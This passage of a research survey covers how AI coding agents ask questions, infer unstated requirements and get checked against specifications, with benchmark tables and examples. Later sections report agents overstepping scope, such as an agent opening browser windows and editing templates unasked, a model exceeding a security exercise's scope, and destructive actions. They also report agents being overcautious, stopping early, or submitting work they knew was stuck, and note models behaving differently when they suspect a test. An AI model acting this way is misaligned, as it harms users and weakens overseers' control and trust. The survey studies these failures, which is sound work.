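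| Model | Short reports with no question, neutral prompt | Same, strong prompt | Full reports with a question, neutral prompt | Same, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

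Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at both with the stronger prompt. Llama began asking about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less, and Qwen never asked. This should have been an easy test, since the short reports looked very different from the full ones. Only questions in the first three turns counted, though, so an agent that explored for longer before asking was scored as having missed the gap.

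HiL-Bench uses newer models and gaps that are harder to spot. It has 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks. Experts put three to five gaps in each by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agent can question a simulated human, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

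| Model | Queries, all facts given | Queries, agent has to ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so guessing was nearly useless. Guessing works more often in ordinary work. Even so, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the programming tasks.

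When the GPT models failed, they tended to act confidently on a wrong assumption, so nothing prompted them to ask. Claude more often detected that something was missing. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Many of these gaps become visible only during the work. In the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A tool that collects every question before the agent has seen the project will probably miss many gaps.

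One remedy is to separate looking for gaps in a request from writing the code. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an assistant in which one model judges whether a request is clear and another writes questions if it isn't. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster used a separate agent to find gaps. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified tasks, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

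### Asking about the right thing

People often complain that agents that ask questions ask too many, or ask about trivia. The 2023 method ClarifyGPT, for example, compares several programs written for the same request, as in the sampling method described earlier, and asks a question if their outputs differ. A bug in one program can therefore prompt a question even when the request was clear.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from possible questions instead. It gives each one two plausible answers and discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For "remove duplicates", it might consider asking whether a repeated number should stay in the list once or be removed entirely. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. At least two of the three programs for each answer have to agree, which limits the effect of a single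 bug. On [1,2,3,2,4], one group returns [1,2,3,4] and the other returns [1,3,4], so CONTRA keeps the question. It would drop a question about whether to use a loop or a dictionary, because the answer wouldn't change the output.

The researchers compared four methods on 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. The figures are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

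| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

ClarifyGPT fits the complaint, since about five in six of its questions were unnecessary. But models that decided for themselves left out four fifths of the questions they needed. CONTRA did better on both counts, although more than half of its questions were unnecessary by this measure. The measure is strict, because a question counts as needed only if it matches one on the benchmark's list, so a sensible question missing from the list counts as unnecessary.

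Training can also make questions more useful. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to write questions for a separate coding agent. They first estimated which kinds of missing information were most strongly linked to success, and found that error messages ranked highest. They then rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, not already answered in the report, answerable by the user, and about the more valuable kinds of information.

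The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports without any questions and 41.6% when given the full reports. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 asked the questions and 36.8% when CLARITI did, a difference of only three reports. CLARITI therefore did about equally well with fewer questions, averaging 3.0 to GPT-5's 5.1. On one report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't have answered, while CLARITI asked no questions.

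Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward, adding 0.3 for a question about a real gap and subtracting 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps found. A model trained this way asked better questions and finished more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about when to ask. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a related idea to agents that search databases or make bookings, rewarding questions that narrow down what the user wants.

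The number of interruptions matters as well as the number of questions. *ClarEval* makes 750 programming problems unclear in three ways each and gives them to eleven agents, which can question a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing constraints, averaging 1.5 exchanges for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and averaged 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions in one message, asking, for example, what type of data to expect and how to sort it. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data, wait for the answer, and then ask about the order.

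The number of exchanges covers only the constraints an agent recovered, so an agent that gives up early can look more efficient than it is. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, took 1.6 exchanges but recovered only 39.6% of the constraints. Codex, another tool running GPT-5, recovered 74.8%, which suggests that the software around a model affects how well it asks. All the agents' instructions encouraged questions, and the problems were small, so these scores are weak evidence of how often agents would ask in a large project.

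### Using the answer in time

An answer helps only if it changes what the collaborator does. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the project for the files anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it had this information and 55% of those where it didn't. Most of the other models succeeded more often when they had asked about files, and the gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 3.5 (60% against 38%). The models chose when to ask, so part of these gaps may come from differences between the problems.

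A failed program doesn't show whether the agent never learned a requirement or learned it but didn't implement it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) distinguishes these cases by letting the agent finish asking questions, then scoring both its answers about the requirements and the program it builds. Its 100 tasks involve building software from scratch, and the models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

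An answer can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and later supplied it at a set point in the run, so the results wouldn't depend on whether the agent asked. They defined each point as a share of the steps an agent takes when it has all the information. The tasks come from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of deliberately incomplete instructions for long jobs. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

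| Kind of task | What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% of the steps | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with software tools | The goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tasks with software tools | The data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code | The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code | The data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
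| Repairing code | A constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but by the halfway point most of the benefit was gone. According to the paper's abstract, an answer past the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer. This holds for some of the tool tasks, but in code repair even the latest answers were better than none, probably because an agent can go back and edit its code. The code results come from only 18 tasks with three models, and some of those tasks were so short that every answer arrived at the first step. Some of the figures must be due to chance, such as agents doing better with an answer after 10% of the steps than with the same information from the start.

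So a programmer or agent who realises halfway through that something is unclear should usually still ask. A late answer is less useful because it can't prevent the rework that earlier steps have already made necessary. In the code repairs, wasted steps rose from 0.7 when the answer came early to 10.4 when it came late.

On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. In simulated office work, with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came, on average, 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

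An agent can ask about the goal right away, read through the project, and then ask its remaining questions together before it writes much code. This reduces the conflict between asking early and HiL-Bench's finding that many gaps appear only once the agent has explored. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, the Claude Sonnet models explored first and asked only what they couldn't find out for themselves. They learned nearly as much with about four questions as Qwen did with six.

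### When the delegator doesn't have the answer

Another objection is that delegators often can't answer the questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig compared the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI with the full problem reports and found that only about 37% asked for something that was in the full report but missing from the short one. Real users may know things they never wrote down, so the share they can answer could be higher. But many questions were about the software's inner workings, which someone who only uses it has no reason to know.

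The researchers think that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's input with useless text. When they trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop. An early version of the model also succeeded only 24.2% of the time, even though 38% of its questions were answerable, but it asked half as many questions as the final version.

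Supporters of asking can reply that the collaborator should choose questions the delegator can answer. A user can paste in an error message but probably can't describe the order in which the program's components run. Someone who has never thought about what "duplicates" means can still choose between the outputs [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4]. TiCoder, an earlier system, similarly asks users to accept or reject tests.

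If the delegator still can't decide, asking may not be worthwhile. In the customer list example, suppose the answer has a 10% chance of preventing the rework instead of 90%. The question then saves 0.3 × 120 × 0.1 = 3.6 minutes, less than the time lost to the interruption. The collaborator would do better to pick a reading, make it easy to change, and show the delegator the result.

The benchmarks hardly test delegators who haven't yet decided what they want. Their designers removed information from complete tasks, so each gap has a settled answer that the simulated user or script already has. Vijayvargiya and Zhou's team acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people, and the comparison of simulated and human customers described earlier found that the simulated customers were.

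The usual defence is that these experiments test the agent's side of the conversation, so every agent must get the same quality of answer. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but it makes asking look more beneficial than it would be with real delegators. How much this matters depends on the question. If answers prevent rework 40% of the time instead of 90%, the question about duplicate customers still saves 14.4 minutes and is clearly worth asking. But when a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess would cause 40 minutes of rework, the same drop reduces the saving from 7.2 minutes to 3.2, which is less than the time lost to a five-minute interruption.

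## The view that the collaborator should infer what is needed

When a delegator can't answer a question, the answer may still be in the project. Supporters of inference want the collaborator to treat the instruction as evidence of what the delegator needs, and to work out the rest from the code, the records and the program's behavior.

Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". A few lines of code would satisfy this request:

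```python
def pay(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(order)
        except Timeout:
            pass  # no reply, so try again
```

But the shop's request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the reply was lost. This code would therefore charge some customers two or three times. An agent that had read the logs would realise that the shop must charge each order exactly once. It would make the program check for an existing charge, including one still being processed, before trying again.

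The other three views would struggle with this case. The owner couldn't have written the requirement down, because it follows from a fact they didn't know. If the agent had asked whether a timed-out payment might have gone through, the owner couldn't have answered. A demonstration would have revealed the problem only if a payment happened to time out. Otherwise, the owner would have heard about it from angry customers.

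The request contains a goal, to get orders paid, and a guess about how to reach it, to try again. The owner is a good authority on the goal, but the guess is only as good as their understanding of the fault, so an agent that follows it exactly can defeat the goal.

The Google DeepMind study found that people already rely on this kind of inference when they brief a colleague. Agents could often make such inferences too, since annotators judged that an agent could have inferred about half of the requirements that users added later in real coding sessions.

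### How TiGanEval tests inference

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea called TiGanEval, which has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. They started with software tasks that had complete instructions and research questions that involve collecting data or making a decision. They then used AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 to turn these into tasks whose owner understands only part of what is needed.

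One agent listed the five requirements and invented an owner with an incomplete and sometimes mistaken idea of the problem. For each requirement the owner didn't know, it also chose a place where a collaborator could discover it, such as the record of a past run. A second agent built the project. The project's starting code followed the owner's mistaken idea, and its records showed what had happened without stating any rule. A third agent looked for leaks and wrote a program from the full instruction to check that the instruction was sufficient. A fourth ran trial attempts and investigated the failures. Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired the faulty ones.

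The agent being tested can read and edit files, replay recorded events, run experiments, and question a simulated owner. The owner answers if they know and otherwise tells the agent to find out from the project. When the agent delivers its work, a hidden test checks all five requirements on new data. If any requirement isn't met, the owner reports one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four deliveries.

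Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the full condition, the agent gets a complete instruction and delivers once. In the partial condition, it gets the owner's incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat the owner's messages as evidence that may be wrong about causes. In the literal condition, it gets the same incomplete instruction and a prompt not to infer further requirements. The partial and literal conditions don't show what an agent would do by default, because one prompt encourages inference and the other forbids it.

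In one task, a manager named Marek wants a program that checks every night whether a company's services still have their approved settings. He explains that the same settings sometimes arrive in a different order and that this shouldn't count as a change, but he doesn't state the other four requirements. The agent has to find those in the project's files and four recorded runs. The program must keep a single record for a problem that lasts several nights, and it must open a new record if the problem clears and later returns. The other two requirements concern how it calculates a compliance score and what it removes when someone deletes a list of approved settings.

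GPT-5.6-Luna immediately met all five requirements when given the full instruction, but only one when given Marek's message. Marek then reported several open records for the same problem. Luna adopted the project's own way of identifying a problem, which removed the duplicates and also fixed the handling of problems that cleared or returned, which nobody had mentioned. After two more reports, it met all five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at first and never met another. It removed the duplicates Marek had described but missed the general rule, and later delivered the same program twice more unchanged.

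### What the models missed

The table shows how often eight strong models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, up to four deliveries | Full, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
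| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

These models' task completion rates fell by 53 to 67 points between the full and partial conditions, which makes their inference look worse than it was, because a single missed requirement fails the whole task. The share of requirements they met fell by 23 to 43 points. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, for example, met 69.4% of the requirements on its first delivery from the partial instruction but completed only 28.1% of the tasks.

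Every model still met more of the requirements on the first delivery when it treated the instruction as evidence than when it followed it literally, with gains of 16 to 34 percentage points. Kimi-K3 roughly doubled its share, from 34.7% to 68.8%. An ordinary agent that had not been forbidden to infer would probably have gained less from being encouraged to do so.

The owner's reports helped too, but mainly with the particular fault each one described. After the first delivery, models fixed 37% to 59% of the reported requirements by the next delivery. They fixed at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner reported them. Models often had difficulty inferring the general rule from a symptom. In one task, the owner reported that a network connection stayed open after a response ended. The rule was that the program must close the connection exactly once, whether the response finishes,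 fails or is abandoned halfway. An agent could fix the reported case and leave the others broken.

Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the test's design. An agent sees at most three reports before its last delivery, each about one failed requirement. If the partial instruction covers none of the five requirements, the agent therefore has to infer at least two by itself. Even so, Kimi-K3 scored within 16 points of its result with the full instruction.

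Liu and colleagues also tested three models in a plan mode, in which the agent explored the project without editing anything, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. None of the three completed more tasks this way. The share of requirements met fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek. It rose by 4.3 points for GPT-5.6-Luna, but most of that rise disappears against Luna's average over three runs without a plan. The agents often stopped exploring too early and planned for only part of the problem. The prompt for the second phase then told them to carry out that plan, which gave them little reason to look further, as can also happen with a specification written too soon.

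The researchers audited 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, including some by four small models that rarely succeeded even with full instructions. In 25 attempts, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and kept defending the replacement. In 21, it replayed recorded events and got output that revealed the fault, but never acted on it. In 11, it fixed only the reported case; in 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it; and in 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter. In 4, its repair broke something that had worked. In the other 24, the agent broke down, for instance by repeating the same action, and 14 of those attempts were by the small Qwen and Gemma models.

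So in at least 46 of the attempts, the agent had access to the relevant rule or the evidence of a fault and didn't use it properly. Giving agents more files to read would not fix this. Having an agent list where the records contradict its program before it delivers might help more.

With full instructions, the eight models completed an average of 89.1% of the software tasks but only 49.0% of the research tasks. With partial instructions, their first deliveries on software tasks met 56 to 81% as many requirements as with full instructions, compared with only 30 to 66% as many on research tasks. A missed software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, but a missed research requirement may not. For example, if an agent compared two batteries at different temperatures, the experiment would run without an error and produce a misleading result. The agent would have to notice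 from earlier records that the temperature should be the same.

### Whether newer models do better

Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models, so their results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 infer requirements. Two benchmarks from November 2026 include some of those models, but neither tests ordinary programming.

*NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, with and without a protocol describing how to do each analysis. Without the protocol, scores for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-astra fell by only 0.045 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for the eight models with downloadable weights fell by an average of 0.38.

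In *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that control devices, the success rate of OpenAI's Astra fell by 36.3 percentage points, from about 81% to 45%, when the instructions left details implicit. Its accuracy on individual settings fell less, by 22.8 points, and it still got many of them right.

The two results are compatible if different kinds of information were missing. A model can learn standard methods of brain-scan analysis in training, so leaving out the protocol may remove little that a strong model doesn't already know. Some of the details missing from the device instructions may have been impossible to recover. The payment example lies between these cases, because general knowledge suggests that a retry could charge someone twice, but only the logs show that this shop's timed-out payments usually succeed. A better model might suspect the problem without the logs, but it would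 still have to read them to be sure.

### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish rules for how their models should interpret instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It should consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards, but also respect their right to make their own decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, allows them to proceed on a reasonable reading of an unclear request if they state their assumptions. Under the spec, they should also stay within the scope agreed with the user and keep side effects small and easy to reverse.

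Under these principles, an agent asked for a retry module should prevent double charges but shouldn't redesign the checkout page. Many cases in between are harder, and the principles leave them to the model's judgement.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for people who build tools on the model, describes what happens when that judgement is wrong. Several of the problems it lists involve doing too little. An agent may ask for approvals it doesn't need, hold back routine work, or report nearby faults in the code without fixing them. On long tasks, the model sometimes stops early with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, especially at lower effort settings. The guide doesn't measure how common these problems are.

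For the unfixed faults, Anthropic advises the delegator to say who owns the code. One sentence can be enough for the whole project. An agent can often see that a function is broken, but it may not be able to tell from the code whether the function belongs to another team that wants to fix it differently.

Such a sentence helps only if the agent acts on it. *MultiVerse* (2026) took tasks that a reference model could already do and added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent reached the right result but broke one of these instructions. Across models, instructions on when to ask and when to proceed were among those broken most often. GPT-6 Astra's violation rate for these was 1.1%, far lower than that of most models.

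### Doing more than the delegator asked

TiGanEval rewards an agent for meeting unstated requirements that any reasonable owner would have, but has no separate penalty for unnecessary changes. In ordinary work, an agent can infer a requirement the delegator doesn't have, or infer the right goal and pursue it in a way the delegator would not have approved.

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to help find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar in his tool Datasette Agent. He gave it a screenshot, asked it to look through the program's dependencies, and left his computer. When he came back, it was opening browser windows, although he had not told it to use a browser.

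Fable had written test pages that imitated the fault. To take screenshots of them, it searched the list of open windows on his machine for the right one. It edited the page templates of Datasette, the software his tool runs on, so that a simulated key press would open the dialog with the scrollbar. It also set up a small local web server to receive measurements from the page. A second Claude model, Opus, then took over the session and found and tested a fix.

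The episode ended well, and Willison watched it with fascination. Fable had understood what he wanted and investigated the fault with sensible experiments. But his request gave little indication of which methods he would accept, and the same methods could have captured private information on another screen or left test code in the templates. An agent can learn what a program must do from logs and old runs, but it can rarely learn from them what the user would let it do to their computer during the investigation.

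The consequences can be much worse when an agent has more access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary programming.

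Developers also test for this behaviour before release. *claude fable 5* reproduces the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on Anthropic's tests of the models. The card acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Earlier models seem to have done so more often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions. Anthropic was fairly confident that the bad behaviour it saw came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. If so, it is an extreme form of the same problem as Willison's browser windows.

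Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than the company's recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the boundaries it has been given. Anthropic bases its safety claims for the model largely on thousands of simulated scenarios, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Opus 5.5's internal activity found signs in 36% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, the scenarios understate how often models exceed their scope. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of the size of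 the effect, or even its direction.

### Where inference should stop

An agent should consider how easily the delegator could undo an action, and whether the decision is the delegator's, the agent's or someone else's. Suppose the agent adding the retry module discovers four things:

| What the agent finds | How easily the delegator could undo a change | Whose decision it is | What the agent should do |
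|---|---|---|---|
| The retry could charge an order twice | Easily, before release | The purpose of the request settles it | Prevent it, and say so |
| Nothing says how many times to retry | Easily | The delegator's, but it is a minor detail | Choose a usual number, and say so |
| The shop charged 40 customers twice last month | With difficulty, once refunds go out | The shop's management | Report the orders and refund nobody |
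| Another team's server causes the timeouts | Perhaps easily | The other team's | Report it and leave the server alone |

The calculation in the previous section covers reversibility. A wrong guess does more harm when the action is hard to undo, so an agent should ask even when it is fairly sure of the answer. The calculation doesn't cover authority. An agent that is 99% certain the management will refund the 40 customers still has no right to spend the money. It should also leave the other team's server as it is, even if it could restore the old settings in seconds, because that team may have a reason for them or may be working on the same fault.

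Whether an inference can be reversed also depends on whether anyone notices it. A delegator can easily undo a code change before release, but many delegators accept AI-written code without reading it. If the agent limits the program to three attempts without saying so, that limit could remain for years. A note at delivery that lists what the agent inferred, and where it found the evidence, gives the delegator a chance to object. The note also exposes rules the agent made up, since the agent would have no evidence to cite for them. It has to be short, because a delegator who doesn't read the code probably won't read a long report.

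Developers can enforce some of these limits with permission systems, which block certain actions until a person approves them. These systems can stop an agent from issuing refunds, but they can't easily detect when an ordinary code change goes beyond the request.

Sometimes the evidence contradicts the delegator. In one TiGanEval task, the owner proposes splitting database text at every comma, but some of the quoted values contain commas. The owner is mistaken about a fact, so the agent can split the text correctly and explain why. But suppose the shop owner wanted the program to stop after one failed payment, even though the logs showed that a second attempt usually worked. The agent should mention the logs and then do as the owner asked, because the owner may have reasons, not recorded in the logs, for not wanting a second attempt.

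## Do tests and formal specifications close the gap?

A delegator has to find out whether the finished program does what they intended. One proposal is to state the requirements in a form that a computer can check. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests left out, whereas a machine-checked proof covers every input. Supporters of this proposal conclude that a checkable specification removes divergence from intent.

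The opposing view is that formal specification only moves the divergence from the code into the specification, because whoever writes the specification has to fill the same gaps. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote both a specification and a program for "remove duplicates" in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The program kept one copy of each number, although the task was to delete every number that appeared more than once. The proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake.

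### From tests to complete specifications

In his 2026 article, Lahiri arranges checkable specifications on a spectrum with four levels.

| Level | What someone writes | What a successful check guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Inputs with their expected outputs | The program is right on those inputs | It fails on any other input |
| Code contracts | Postconditions and similar checks that run with the program | This run broke none of the checks | A later run breaks one, or the checks miss something |
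| Logical contracts | Statements about all permitted inputs, in a language such as Dafny | The program meets the statements on every permitted input | The statements are wrong or too weak |
| Domain-specific languages | A complete description in a notation made for one kind of program | A tool generates code that matches the description | The description is wrong |

Tests and code contracts work in any common programming language, so most projects could adopt them now. Logical contracts need a program verifier and usually much more writing. The levels are also useful together, since a few tests can reveal that a postcondition is wrong before anyone tries to prove it.

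A system called 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the English text of an internet standard into a small language for describing data formats. A verified compiler then turns the description into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. The compiler ensures that the parser matches the description, but the agents can still misread the English, so the system generates test messages to check their translation.

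### Settling a reading with TiCoder

TiCoder, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, uses tests to find out which reading the delegator has in mind. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests from the delegator's request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one.
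4. The delegator answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the program doesn't have to handle that input. In one version, a delegator who rejects a test also types the correct output.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test.
6. When the questions run out or reach a set limit, it shows the remaining programs together with the approved tests.

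Suppose a delegator asks for the shared elements of two lists, and the model writes ten programs (the numbers are invented). For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], all ten return [2,3], so a test on that input scores 0. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], six return [2] and four return [2,2]. A test that expects [2,2] scores 4/6, or 0.67, so TiCoder shows it first. If the delegator rejects it, TiCoder discards the four programs that keep repeats. The delegator has then decided whether repeats count without reading any code, and perhaps without having thought about repeats before.

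In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant each time. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five candidates. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and discarded programs that conflicted with the answers.

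| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the correct output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. The experiment also somewhat favoured TiCoder, because the researchers chose tests that would each catch one or two faulty programs and explained the task to anyone who was unsure of it. The result is therefore good evidence that examples help people recognise a program that matches a known intent, but weaker evidence about delegators whose intent is still unsettled.

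Typing an output seems harder than judging one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1,2,4,6] accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues want users to be able to skip a question.

They also ran a larger experiment in which the answers came from a reference solution. On one set of Python exercises, GPT-4's top program was correct for 67% of problems before any answers, 82% after one and 84% after five. People would do worse because they make mistakes. In the first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the tool needed 1.5 to 1.7 questions on average to reach a test that matched the intent.

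TiCoder can't correct a misreading that all the candidate programs share, which the DevIntent results suggest is common.

### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Nobody can list every correct and incorrect behaviour, so Lahiri estimates soundness and completeness from a set of tests. The specification counts as sound if it accepts the expected output of every test. To estimate completeness, a script alters each expected output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping a number, and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

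One specification in the evaluation was for the shared-elements task. GPT-4 had written it in Dafny, and the researchers who compiled the dataset had labelled it "strong", their highest rating. In Python it would look like this:

```python
for x in result:
    assert x in a and x in b

assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The loop checks that everything in the result occurs in both lists, and the last line checks that nothing in the result repeats. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5]. The specification accepts it, so it is sound on this test. It rejects [6], which is in only one of the lists, but it accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5], and its completeness score was only 0.6. It even accepts an empty list, which contains nothing that could fail either check, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification.

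The specification needs the reverse condition as well:

```python
for x in a:
    if x in b:
        assert x in result
```

Now the empty list fails, and so do [4] and [5].

Lahiri's script could process 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. It found two more that were weaker than their "strong" label implied. One was supposed to require the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it accepted any result at least that large. The script also rejected a few correct specifications because someone had miscopied a test, giving the cube of 5 as 25.

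The scores are only as reliable as the tests they are based on, so someone who knows the intent still has to supply examples for which the possible readings give different results.

### Bugs that generated postconditions catch

AI-written postconditions can find real bugs even if they describe only part of what a program should do. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested this on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects. They had GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, write postconditions from programmers' comments in the code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the faulty version broke it and the repaired version did not.

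The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. In one case, a comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, but the program sometimes printed longer lines. GPT-4 turned the comment into a check on line length, which the faulty program failed.

The figure of one in eight combines results from two models and two prompts, with ten postconditions per function for each combination. The best single combination caught 47 bugs (9%). Of every 100 postconditions it produced, about 73 compiled and 39 agreed with the repaired program. The other 34 that compiled would have rejected correct behaviour. The researchers knew which functions contained the bugs and had the repaired code to compare against, but a developer with only the faulty program couldn't easily tell those false alarms from real bugs.

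Current models would probably do better than these two. But the method finds disagreements between the code and its comments, so it can't catch a requirement missing from both.

### Code that fits the tests

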